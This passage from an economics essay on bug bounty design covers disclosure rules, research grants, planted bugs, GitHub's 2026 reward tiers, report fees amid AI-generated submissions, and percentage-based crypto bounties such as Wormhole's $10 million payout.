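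Ordinary audit contests come close to the hidden, shared design. Sherlock restricts who can see submissions while a contest is running. If the code has only one serious flaw and nobody finds anything else, the discount for duplicates lowers every finder's points equally, so the finders split the pool evenly. Keeping findings secret for a few weeks also does little harm if the code isn't yet in use, but the delay could be disastrous for a system that already holds people's money.

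In the Fusaka contest, by contrast, developers published each fix as soon as they had a valid report, and anyone who reported the same flaw afterwards got nothing. Researchers earned double points in the first week and one and a half times the points in the second. The Ethereum Foundation wanted to fix flaws quickly because the upgrade was due to go live in December. In Halac, Kartik and Liu's model, publishing news of successes while paying several finders would weaken the incentive to search. But the prize in their model is fixed, whereas Fusaka's pool grew to at least $500,000 once someone found a high-severity flaw. Participants who saw a fix for such a flaw could therefore take a rival's success as good news about their own pay.

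OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties, with their first-finder prize and non-disclosure agreements, look most like the worst row of the table. Under the model, telling all participants as soon as someone has won would improve any bounty with these terms at very little expense.

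## Paying for the search: research grants and planted bugs

A contest pays only the people who find something, and some software has no serious flaw to find. A sponsor can instead pay people to look, as Google has done since 2015 with small grants to researchers. Three economists in Zurich have proposed that the sponsor plant a bug in its own software and offer a reward for it, so that there is always something to find.

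### Google's grants

Google announced its vulnerability research grants in January 2015 (Google, 2015). It pays a grant before the research begins, "with no strings attached", and still pays the usual bounty for any bug the researcher finds. The maximum grant was $3,133.70 at launch and remains so in Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules*. Grants start at $500 for testing newly launched products, and at $1,337 for testing especially sensitive products or checking whether a recent fix works. In June 2021 Google added grants for finding ways to abuse its products. *Announcing New Abuse Research Grants Program* (Hupa, Henson and Straka, 2021) described these as up-front awards for top researchers.

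At $100 an hour, the largest grant pays for about 31 hours of work and the smallest for five, while a serious bug can take months to find. In 2018 Google expected to offer each participant three to six grants a year, which would have totaled between $1,500 and about $18,800.

Google also explains in its rules why it didn't simply raise its bounties. It wanted to reward time spent on services that probably have no bugs, and it benefits from knowing which products are hard to break into. A bounty programme can't easily provide that information, because a product with no reports may be secure, or researchers may just not have looked at it.

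Kamil Hismatullin, a student, received an early grant of $1,337 to look for certain kinds of flaw in YouTube's tools for video makers, Threatpost reports. He found that he could delete any video on the site, and Google paid him another $5,000. Vela Nava (2016) used the case in *Google Security Rewards* to show that the grants were working, but one success chosen by the sponsor can't show how often grants lead to findings.

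In 2020, grant holders sent Google more than 200 reports, which revealed more than 100 vulnerabilities (Google, *Vulnerability Reward Program*, 2021). That is roughly $4,000 in grants for each vulnerability, before any bounty. But the grant holders were frequent bug hunters who would have found some of the bugs anyway. If the grants led to only a quarter of the discoveries, each extra bug cost about $16,000. Google doesn't say how serious the bugs were.

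More than a third of that year's grants were also a response to the pandemic. *Research Grants to support Google VRP Bug Hunters during COVID-19* (Hupa, 2020) announced a $1,337 grant for everyone who had submitted at least two paid reports since 2018. These grants were partly financial support for regular contributors, which may be why spending halved the following year.

| Year | Grants | Researchers | Average per researcher | Google's bounties that year |
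|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $400,000 | more than 180 | about $2,200 | $6.7 million |
| 2021 | over $200,000 | more than 120 | about $1,700 | $8.7 million |
| 2022 | over $250,000 | more than 170 | about $1,500 | $12 million |

In 2022 Google also ran a pilot that doubled the bounty for bugs found under selected grants, according to its *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2023). The next annual review, *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), didn't mention grants, and *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives no total for them. The grants do seem to continue, since *Expanding Transparency*, which sets out Google's policy of publishing large bounty reports submitted from December 2026, exempts reports made under a grant. But outsiders can no longer tell how much Google spends on grants or what it gets for the money.

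### Paying people who might not search

A sponsor that pays in advance can't easily tell whether the researcher did any work. Suppose someone receives the maximum grant of $3,134 for a product that would take $3,000 of their time to test properly, with a 1% chance of finding a bug worth $100,000. They end up about $1,100 ahead on average if they do the work and $3,134 ahead if they don't, so the grant gives them a good reason to apply but no financial reason to search.

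Google deals with this mainly by choosing people with a good record. Its application form warns that anyone who has never reported a vulnerability and has no invitation has very little chance of being accepted. Invitation-only bounty tiers work much the same way. Someone who has spent years finding bugs probably enjoys it and will keep doing it, so the sponsor doesn't need to watch them closely.

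But a researcher's record shows what they did when they were paid only for results. Google also promises that a fruitless grant won't hurt a researcher's chances of getting another, and that neither the size nor the frequency of grants depends on earlier results, so researchers already in the pool have little to lose by doing a poor job. Selecting on past record also shuts out newcomers, who, on Maillart and colleagues' evidence, often find what everyone else has missed.

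Google asks grant holders to fill in an optional survey about what they examined. Making it optional is odd, because when a grant holder finds nothing, a list of what they tried is most of what Google gets from the grant. A compulsory survey would help, although a written account is weaker proof of work now that AI agents can write one. Google says the average bug report has tripled in length since agents began writing them.

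AI companies can observe effort more easily, at least when researchers test a model on the company's own servers. In its 2024 jailbreak round, Anthropic could see that only 183 of the 405 people it invited were active, even by a fairly low standard. It could have paid a small grant to those 183 and nothing to the others. But if researchers knew that sending prompts earned money, some would write a script to do it.

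### Evidence from science funding

Science funders face the same problem with much larger sums. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity, funds scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, mostly pays for defined projects, reviews them sooner and is less tolerant of failure.

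Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes investigators with government-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Hughes investigators were already exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the charity's funding. The researchers weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

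This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pay for uncertain searches, but the institute's funding differs considerably from Google's grants. The institute funds its investigators generously for years and can decline to renew an appointment, while Google pays for a few days and promises not to hold failure against anyone. The study also can't fully separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the money and prestige of a Hughes appointment.

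A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of the payment rule better. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports experiments in which 379 people chose between a safe strategy and an untested one. In the main experiment, participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there was likely to do badly at first.

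| How subjects were paid | Subjects | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 cents a round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the experiment halfway | 71 | 45% |
| The same threat, with $2.50 compensation | 78 | 65% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start chose the business district in about half of all rounds, compared with less than a fifth for those paid only on the last ten rounds. The profit-share group tended to adjust the old recipe instead of looking for a better location, and its more risk-averse members did worst. People on a fixed wage were free to experiment but did so less carefully. Only 55% of them kept proper notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid only on the last ten rounds.

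For a bug hunter, the closest equivalent of the business district is the supply of easy bugs that pay small, fairly dependable bounties. On this evidence, a grant alone should produce some half-hearted exploration, and a grant plus a large bounty, which is roughly what Google offers, should do better. The fall from 80% to 45% under the threat of early termination also supports Google's promise not to penalise people who find nothing, even though it makes it easier to do no work.

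I would not lean on these percentages, however.

The stakes were small, with subjects earning about $24 on average for an hour. A better location also definitely existed, whereas a bug hunter can't be sure there is anything to find and can leave at any time. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University registered a repeat, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, which was due to end in April 2026, but the registry lists it as ongoing.

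### Planting a bug

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes a payment for searching that only people who search can collect. The sponsor hides a bug in its software, announces that it has done so and offers a reward for finding it. People who look for the planted bug may also find a real one.

In their model, a real bug exists with probability μ, and if it exists, each searcher finds it with probability q. The sponsor offers a bounty v for the real bug and vₐ for the planted one, which each searcher finds with probability qₐ. The sponsor can choose qₐ by making the planted bug easier or harder to find. If several people find the same bug, one of them is chosen at random to receive the bounty.

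People keep joining until the average payment has fallen to the cost of searching. With a very large crowd, only those with the lowest cost, c, take part, and the expected number of searchers κ solves

cκ = μv(1 − e^(−qκ)) + vₐ(1 − e^(−qₐκ))

The left side is the total cost of everyone's searching, and the right side is the sponsor's expected total payout. The term 1 − e^(−qκ) is the chance that at least one person finds the real bug if it exists.

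Suppose a search costs $1,000, the sponsor has $100,000 to offer, and μ and q are both 0.1. If the sponsor offers the whole budget for the real bug, a lone searcher can expect 0.1 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $1,000, which just covers the cost. A second searcher would reduce that expected payout, so the solution is κ = 0 and nobody searches.

Now let the sponsor move $20,000 to a planted bug that every searcher finds. In thousands of dollars, the equation becomes

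κ = 8(1 − e^(−0.1κ)) + 20(1 − e^(−κ))

The solution is about 27.5 searchers, who have a 94% chance of finding the real bug if there is one. Other ways of splitting the same budget give:

| Planted bug's bounty | Real bug's bounty | Expected searchers | Chance of finding an existing real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $5,000 | $95,000 | 11.5 | 68% |
| $10,000 | $90,000 | 17.4 | 82% |
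| $20,000 | $80,000 | 27.5 | 94% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 55.0 | 99.6% |

Each searcher costs the sponsor $1,000 on average, so going from 27.5 searchers to 55 doubles the expected cost for a small gain. By the model's formula for the best number of searchers, the $20,000 split is ideal if finding the bug is worth about $1.56 million to the sponsor. If it is worth less than $100,000, no search is worth paying for.

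The planted bug looks unusually effective in this example because the starting budget is only just too small. With $150,000 on the real bug and nothing planted, about nine people would search and have a 58% chance of finding it. Raising the bounty to about $294,000 would attract 27.5 people, the same number as putting $20,000 on a planted bug, at the same average cost of $27,500. So in this model a planted bug helps only a sponsor that can't promise a large enough bounty. It also changes who bears the risk. With the larger bounty, the sponsor usually pays nothing, but with the planted bug it pays $20,000 even if its software is perfect.

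Grants could achieve the same result if the sponsor could observe effort. Dividing $20,000 among 27 researchers gives each about $740, and each one's share of a possible $80,000 bounty is worth about $280 more. Together these just cover the $1,000 cost of searching. But a researcher who took the grant without searching would save $1,000 and give up only $280. The planted bug removes that temptation, because people who don't search can't find it.

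*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, which summarises a closely related model, finds that adding paid experts can also make a bounty more efficient, even though fewer members of the public take part. It finds that even an unlimited crowd may miss a bug unless searching is no burden to some of its members, for instance because they enjoy it. A planted bug is much less necessary in a programme with many such people.

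### Where the model could fail

The model assumes that researchers care only about their average payment. In the example, 96% of searchers still earn nothing, because only one of them wins the $20,000. A risk-averse researcher with $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility would value the chance at about $870 and would not search. Sharing the planted bug's bounty equally would help, since each searcher would get about $730 for certain at no extra cost to the sponsor.

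A more serious problem is that the model assumes a single search covers both bugs, whereas real researchers can stop as soon as they find the planted one. Suppose that finding it takes $100 of work, a tenth of the total, and that only the remaining $900 of work gives any chance of finding the real bug. About 200 people would then compete for the $20,000. None of them would go on, because even a lone researcher could expect only 0.1 × 0.1 × $80,000 = $800 from the rest of the search, less than the $900 it would cost. The sponsor would have spent $20,000 and learned nothing about real bugs.

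If the planted bug took half of the effort instead, about ten people would keep searching, and together they would have a 64% chance of finding the real one. The sponsor should therefore avoid planting an easy bug. In the original example, making the planted bug as hard to find as the real one reduces the number of searchers from 27.5 to only 25.9, and the chance of finding the real bug from 94% to 92%. But only two or three people would then find the planted bug, so sharing its bounty would no longer give everyone a dependable payment.

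The planted bug has to be hard to find, but the search for it also has to take people through the places where a real one might be, and the sponsor doesn't know where those are. Researchers may also find a shortcut, such as comparing the new code with an older public version to see what the sponsor changed. If the sponsor announces that someone has found the planted bug, the other researchers lose much of their reason to continue, so the sponsor should keep such reports secret until the search ends.

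### Proving that the sponsor planted it

A planted bug also creates a new award risk. If the real bug pays $80,000 and the planted one $20,000, a dishonest sponsor could save $60,000 by claiming that it had planted a real bug. It could also announce a planted bug that doesn't exist. Gersbach and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this:

- The sponsor encrypts the original and altered code and sends both to participants before the search. A trusted third party, such as the bounty platform, releases the keys at the end.
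- The sponsor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the altered code, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read it during the search, and the sponsor can't change it before opening it.
- The sponsor publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the software contains a bug without revealing where it is or how it works.
- A notary confirms in writing that the sponsor planted the bug.

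Only the zero-knowledge proof lets researchers check for themselves that a bug exists before they start work. It is also the hardest to produce, because the tools work poorly on bugs that take many steps to trigger. The sponsor can make this easier by planting a bug the tools handle well. Under the encryption scheme, a trusted party could toss a weighted coin to decide whether the sponsor plants a bug. Researchers who care only about the average payout would find a 50% chance that a $40,000 bug exists as attractive as a certain $20,000 bug.

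Gersbach and colleagues report no trial of their proposal in a real bounty programme, so nobody knows how researchers would respond. The safest place to try it would be software that isn't yet in use, because a criminal could exploit a planted vulnerability in a live system.

A trial could be worthwhile even for a sponsor with plenty of money. Gersbach and colleagues point out that triage staff could prioritize reports from people who had found the planted bug. The sponsor can also estimate how many people are searching from the number who find it. If in-house tests suggest that half of competent researchers would find it and 12 people report it, about 24 were probably looking.

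That estimate would make it much easier to interpret a bounty that nobody wins. In the $20,000 example, if 27.5 people search and nobody reports a real bug, the probability that one exists falls from 10% to about 0.7%. If the whole budget is offered for the real bug and nobody searches, the probability stays at 10%. An AI company could plant a weakness in a test copy of its safeguards for the same purpose. If no participant found it, the lack of reported universal jailbreaks would be poor evidence that the safeguards work.

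## GitHub's 2026 split between public and invited researchers

In July 2026 GitHub, a site where more than 180 million developers store and share code, cut its public bounties by at least half. It now pays invited researchers three to four times as much as it pays everyone else for the same kind of flaw. GitHub wanted to reduce a growing queue of reports, many of them poor and written with AI tools that had made reports very easy to produce.

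### Cheap to write, expensive to check

The database company Turso closed its bounty in May 2026. It said that a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate but hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* The programmer Bram Cohen explains in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that working out a possible attack used to take much longer than checking it, so people rarely sent in a report with only a 1% chance of being right. Now such a report takes almost no effort to write.

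Suppose checking a report costs a sponsor $75, roughly what Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report would cost at $100 an hour. If one in four reports deserves payment, the sponsor spends $300 on checking for each one it pays. If one in 20 does, it spends $1,500, and if one in 1,000 does, it spends $75,000, far more than most bounties.

Large rewards make this worse. If a report costs $1 to produce, a $10,000 bounty makes it worth sending when its chance of being paid is above one in 10,000. A $100,000 bounty lowers that threshold to one in 100,000. The large prizes that sponsors offer for rare flaws therefore also attract the reports least likely to earn them.

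### Valid reports are growing too

Some of the extra reports are valid. In April and May 2026, the American company Jump Crypto ran a month-long contest on Firedancer, its software that helps run the Solana blockchain. According to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*, 162 researchers sent 809 reports containing 127 distinct findings. Almost half of the valid reports were duplicates, so roughly 250 of the 809 were valid. At one point 299 reports were waiting for review.

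At curl, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered from under 5% to 15 or 16% by April 2026, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, according to The Hacker News (2026). Compared with a 5% rate at the 2025 volume, that is roughly six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities and nearly 80% more reports that weren't vulnerabilities. Still, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said most reports were now of high quality.

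Valid reports have also become cheap to produce. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* reports that an AI coding agent produced verified demonstrations for 39 of 103 bugs with bounties. For five bugs with $55,000 bounties, the cost was $1.87 to $17.99 per bug. Demonstrating a bug in a benchmark is easier than finding a new one, but if one person can demonstrate a bug for a few dollars, many others can too.

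A sponsor needs different remedies for invalid reports and duplicates. Requiring a working demonstration should stop most guesses, but it does little about duplicates, because 20 people can each demonstrate the same real flaw. Immunefi has introduced a tool that can flag a duplicate before the researcher submits it, according to Ng (2026), *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

### GitHub's two bounty tables

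GitHub tightened its rules in two steps. In May, GitHub said it was receiving more legitimate reports, but also more reports of theoretical attacks with no evidence of harm. It began requiring a working demonstration of what an attacker could do. It also replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that led to a fix but involved no significant security risk.

The new payments, which GitHub (2026) announced in July, apply to reports from 27 July onwards:

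| Severity | Earlier public range | Public payment now | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617 to $2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000 to $10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000 to $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the invited tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Invited researchers also get faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. GitHub didn't specify in its announcement how recent the findings must be or whether everyone who qualifies gets an invitation. On its website just before the change, GitHub still asked for $20,000 in earnings and two reports over two years, and said that meeting this test guaranteed nothing.

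A researcher can qualify for the invited group with one critical finding, two high ones or seven low ones. At the new public rates, either of the first two routes earns the researcher $10,000 in total, while the third earns $1,750. GitHub says it wants to reward better reports instead of more of them, but the third route admits researchers who have never found a serious flaw.

Like Google's research grants, GitHub's invited tier is a bet on researchers with a good record. But Google's 2024 reward increase also led the best newcomers to contribute more, and GitHub now offers newcomers much less.

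### Fixed payments and the fight over severity

Researchers who reported a critical flaw used to know only that they would earn at least $20,000. Now they know the base amount once GitHub has agreed on the severity. GitHub says fixed sums also reduce its staff's work. It can still add a discretionary bonus, so the listed sum is a minimum.

However, fixed payments make the severity grade matter more. Under the old table, the high range ended and the critical range began at $20,000, so a flaw on the borderline might have earned about the same with either grade. Now it earns a public researcher $10,000 if graded critical or $5,000 if graded high. If the two grades are equally likely, the expected payment is $7,500, with a standard deviation of $2,500. An invited researcher loses $12,500 if a flaw is downgraded from high to medium.

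Researchers now know what a finding will pay once it has a severity grade, but more money depends on which grade it gets. Whether they are better off depends on how predictably GitHub grades. GitHub has promised to explain its severity decisions more clearly, which probably helps researchers more under the new table than it would have under the old one.

### A newcomer with one serious finding

Under its public reward table, GitHub pays a newcomer $10,000 for a critical flaw, while an invited researcher would get at least $30,000 for the same report. The finding qualifies the newcomer for the invited tier, but GitHub doesn't promise in its announcement to make up the difference.

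The invitation is worth little to someone who is unlikely to find another critical flaw. If they have a 5% chance of finding one each year, the higher rate adds an average of $1,000 a year, compared with $20,000 for someone who finds one every year. GitHub's design therefore works well for a small group of regular finders, but it underpays anyone who makes a single exceptional finding. When serious flaws are rare, that may include many of the people who find them.

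It also gives a newcomer with two critical flaws a reason to report only one at first. If an invitation is certain and d is the chance that somebody else reports the second flaw in the meantime, waiting pays more on average when

(1 − d) × $30,000 > $10,000

which holds for any d below two thirds. If the chance of an invitation is only 50%, waiting still pays when d is below one half. Meanwhile GitHub remains exposed to the second flaw. It could remove this incentive by paying the invited rate for the finding that qualifies a researcher, at a cost of about $20,000 for each person who qualifies with a critical flaw.

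GitHub also limits researchers to four initial submissions if their HackerOne Signal score, which reflects the quality of their past reports, is below an undisclosed threshold. A newcomer who has already found a critical flaw can still report it, but the limit makes it harder to learn by trial and error. If each of a beginner's reports has a 25% chance of being valid, the chance that all four fail is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The Hacker News adds that the limit leaves little room for a legitimate finding that GitHub initially underrates.

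OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that it raised the midpoints of its security rewards for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. It also added a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses for researchers in higher tiers. Regulars still earn more than newcomers, but they get a bonus on top of the base payment instead of being paid from a separate, higher reward table.

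### Other programmes' responses

Curl stopped paying bounties altogether on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project had recently received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports and hoped that people would still report real vulnerabilities without payment.

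It is hard to say how much of the improvement at curl came from ending the bounty. More capable AI models arrived in February, and HackerOne and HackenProof both describe that month as a turning point in AI-assisted reporting. Better tools could have improved the reports even if curl had kept paying. Curl is also so widely used that researchers gain a reputation by finding flaws in it. An obscure project that stopped paying might get no reports at all.

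Other sponsors have narrowed their programmes or paused them:

- HackerOne stopped accepting new reports to its Internet Bug Bounty in March while it reconsidered the incentives for finding and fixing flaws. The programme had run since 2013.
- Google said in April that its Chrome and Android rewards would favour kinds of flaw that automated tools still struggle to find. It asked for short reports containing little more than a way to reproduce the problem. It later paused product reports to its open-source programme.
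- Apple capped submissions.
- Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) raised the required quality and novelty of reports on the Firefox browser, but kept changes to the reporting process small so that successful researchers could carry on as before.

Google's approach is the most closely aimed at rare flaws. Google has little reason to pay outsiders for flaws its own tools would soon have found. But the remaining flaws are harder to find, so researchers run a greater risk of finding nothing, and Google will have to pay more for each flaw if it wants them to keep looking.

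Platforms are also controlling who can submit reports and how many. According to Ng, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, when reports rose 22% from the previous quarter. In October it gave customers more control over the number of reports their public programmes receive. HackenProof, which received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, says AI triages 70% of them without human help.

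### Charging for each report

In October 2026 Jump Crypto began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each Firedancer report they want considered for a bounty. One SOL was then worth about $100, and researchers lose it even if the report is a duplicate. In return, Jump Crypto doubled most rewards until 20 November, to between $2,000 and $200,000, so the regular range is $1,000 to $100,000.

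Other bounty programs had already required researchers to give up money to submit a report. In August, Anza, another developer of Solana software, required researchers to destroy half a SOL per report in a contest that paid 315 to 25,000 SOL, according to Colosseum (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's bounty, which pays up to $1 million, also requires a small payment that nobody receives.

If q is the chance that a report earns a reward, R is the reward and f is the charge, sending a finished report pays on average only if

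q × R > f, or q > f / R

The chance q has to cover everything that could go wrong: the flaw may not be real, someone else may have reported it, or the sponsor may refuse to pay. With a $100 charge, the cut-off is 10% for a $1,000 reward and 0.1% for a $100,000 reward. These invented examples use Firedancer's regular rewards:

| Report | Chance of reward | Reward | Expected reward | Average result after the charge |
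|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced claim of a minor flaw | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | −$99 |
| Honest but doubtful report of a minor flaw | 8% | $1,000 | $80 | −$20 |
| Honest long shot at a critical flaw | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | +$1,900 |
| Mass-produced claim of a critical flaw | 1 in 500 | $100,000 | $200 | +$100 |

A spammer who sends 200 of the mass-produced minor claims would lose $20,000 in charges to earn $200 on average, so the charge stops this spam completely. An honest report with a small chance of revealing a critical flaw is still well worth sending. But someone who sends 50 such reports would lose $5,000 in charges and still have a 36% chance of earning nothing, which could rule out people with little money to spare.

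The charge doesn't stop mass-produced reports that claim critical flaws. A sponsor could raise it above $200 for those reports, but may not want to, because checking them can be worthwhile. The sponsor gains from reading a report when q × (V − R) > k, where q is the chance that the report is valid, V is the value of learning about the flaw, R is the reward and k is the cost of checking. If V is $1 million and R is $100,000, a one-in-500 chance is worth $1,800, much more than a few hours of checking would cost. But checking 500 such reports at three hours each would take 1,500 hours for every flaw found, so the difficulty is finding enough skilled staff.

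### A destroyed fee or a refundable deposit

Cohen would prefer a deposit of about $100, which the sponsor returns for any earnest report, even a mistaken one. If researchers lose the deposit only when a report is invalid, and v is the chance that the sponsor judges it valid, the condition becomes

q × R > (1 − v) × f

A researcher might be 90% sure that a minor flaw is real but have only a 10% chance of being first to report it. With a $1,000 reward, the expected payment is $90, which is less than a destroyed fee of $100 but more than the average loss of $10 under a deposit.

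The sponsor might welcome fewer duplicates, but a researcher can't tell whether anyone else has reported the same flaw. If everyone who finds it assumes that someone else has reported it, nobody will. Duplicates can also make a fee expensive overall. If Firedancer's spring contest had charged one SOL for each of its 809 reports, researchers would have destroyed about $640 for every distinct finding, including about $100 for each valid duplicate.

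A deposit creates new award risk, though, because someone has to decide whether a mistaken report was made in good faith, and a sponsor that keeps lost deposits profits by deciding it wasn't. Cohen warns that scammers could set up fake programmes, collect deposits and never pay a bounty. Destroying the money removes that incentive, but then it can't help pay for triage. One reader of Cohen's post suggested giving lost deposits to charity, which would also keep the sponsor from profiting by rejecting reports.

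### Making researchers check their own work

The idea of charging testers for the cost of handling their reports goes back at least to a 2002 proposal by Stuart Schechter. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags wrote in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* that charging testers would put off many researchers and that nobody did it in practice. They modelled gentler ways to get researchers to check a possible flaw before reporting it.

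In their model, researchers divide their time between finding possible flaws and checking them. A sponsor that pays for valid reports and ignores invalid ones gives researchers no reason to check anything. Checking wouldn't earn them another bounty, and they can use the time to find more possible flaws. Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies:

- An accuracy threshold accepts reports only from people with a high enough share of valid ones. HackerOne's Signal requirement, which GitHub now uses, works this way.
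- A rate limit restricts how many reports each person may send in a given period.
- A "validation reward" deducts money for each invalid report, usually alongside a higher bounty. It works much like a deposit that researchers lose only when they are wrong.

In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing it, and one possible flaw in five is real. When some people are good at checking and others are bad, the accuracy threshold improves the sponsor's result by up to 31%, the rate limit by 13% and the validation reward by 52%. The validation reward does best because it lets each person decide how much checking is worthwhile. Good checkers start checking once the deduction exceeds about 6% of the cost of processing a report, while bad checkers need a deduction of at least half that cost.

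Unlike the deductions in the model, Firedancer's charge also applies to valid reports. Ignoring duplicates, charging $100 per report has the same effect on a researcher as deducting $100 for each invalid report and cutting every bounty by $100. That cut is a tenth of Firedancer's smallest regular reward and a thousandth of its largest. The sponsor does worse than in the model, where it keeps the deductions, because the SOL that Firedancer charges is destroyed.

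The model gives every valid report the same average value, so it can't show what happens when one report in a thousand matters more than all the others. In that case, the percentages greatly understate the harm from losing a few valid reports. Laszka and colleagues also found that when bounties are too low, none of the three policies helps the sponsor, and strict policies can drive researchers away. Jump Crypto raised its rewards when it introduced its charge, at least for a few weeks. GitHub cut its public rewards while imposing an accuracy threshold, so it runs a greater risk of losing newcomers who would have found something serious.

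## Cryptocurrency bounties set as a share of the money at risk

Whoever finds a flaw in a smart contract may be able to take the cryptocurrency inside. This makes the flaw's value to a criminal much clearer than it is for flaws in Google's or GitHub's systems, which the companies can only estimate. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) points out that a contract's balance is often a direct measure of what an attack would earn. Anyone can look up that balance, and some contracts have held more than $1 million per line of code.

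The platform Immunefi therefore encourages cryptocurrency projects to pay the finder a share of the money at risk, usually 10%.

### Ten per cent, up to a limit

Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) gives the example of a $20 million bounty for a flaw that could cost a project $200 million. Real programmes often pay much less because they cap the reward. One current programme on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds affected, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. The 10% rate therefore applies only when between $500,000 and $10 million is at risk. The finder of a flaw that exposes $500 million would get $1 million, or 0.2%.

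The minimum is meant to stop researchers from holding back a report. If a new contract contains $100,000, a 10% bounty with no minimum would pay $10,000, and the finder might wait for customers to deposit more. With a $50,000 minimum, the finder earns nothing extra by waiting until the contract holds more than $500,000.

The payments are very uneven. Between January 2021 and February 2026, 593 programmes on Immunefi paid $107.3 million for confirmed critical flaws. The mean payment was $114,355 but the median was $20,000, and the largest, at $10 million, made up about 9% of the total. In an earlier breakdown in The Block that covers all severities, critical flaws accounted for 21% of the paid reports and 88% of the money.

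Critical flaws aren't especially rare on Immunefi. In any calendar year, about half of the active programmes receive at least one report of a critical flaw, and 94% of those that have run for five years or more have paid for one. Immunefi sells these programmes and uses the figures to argue that every project needs a programme. Payouts in the millions are much rarer. In February 2026, a researcher known as ily2 earned $3 million for one flaw, according to Cryptoast's *Un hacker white-hat empoche 3 millions de dollars*.

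The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that in the first half of 2026, Immunefi paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs, or roughly $16,000 each, while thieves took about $972 million from the industry. Immunefi says attackers are moving away from contract code and towards the systems and operations around it, so larger bounties might not have prevented most of those losses.

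### Wormhole's $10 million payment

Wormhole is a bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. In February 2022 a thief stole about $323 million from it, and Wormhole opened a bounty on Immunefi soon afterwards. On 24 February a researcher known as satya0x reported a different flaw.

Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* explains how the bug worked. Wormhole had split its contract into two parts. The first held the funds and passed every instruction to the second, which contained the code. A group of "guardians" had to approve any upgrade, but an earlier bug fix had left the second part with no guardians registered. An attacker could have registered as the guardian, approved a fake upgrade and made the second part delete itself. The first part would then have passed its instructions to an empty address, and nobody could have repaired it, because the upgrade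 code was in the deleted part.

Wormhole's contract held $736 million when satya0x reported the flaw, according to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*. Wormhole fixed the flaw that day and paid its maximum reward of $10 million, or 1.4% of the funds exposed. A 10% bounty would have been $73.6 million. The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* appeared on 20 May 2022, so satya0x waited at most 85 days for the money.

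The bug would have let satya0x lock up $736 million but not take it, so reporting it did not mean giving up that sum. A criminal might have tried to extort Wormhole or bet on a fall in cryptocurrency prices, but both are much harder than moving funds to one's own account. In a statement after the payment, satya0x expressed pride in having prevented a threat to the whole system and praised Immunefi as a neutral third party.

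The case is better evidence that a project will sometimes pay its full advertised maximum, though Wormhole had lost $323 million three weeks earlier, which may have made it more willing to pay. Wormhole has since reduced its bounties. Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022) lists a range of $100,000 to $1 million for a critical flaw as of November 2026.

### Injective's $50,000 offer

A researcher known as al_f4lc0n had a much worse experience with Injective, a blockchain built for trading. Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure* reports that the researcher found that any user could place orders on behalf of any other. An attacker could have created a worthless token, forced other people's accounts to buy it at any price and moved the proceeds to another blockchain. The researcher estimated that this put more than $500 million at risk.

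Injective fixed the flaw. The researcher says it then went silent for three months, offered $50,000 against an advertised maximum of $500,000, and hadn't paid even that when the complaint became public in March 2026. Injective did not answer Protos' request for comment before publication, so this account comes only from the researcher.

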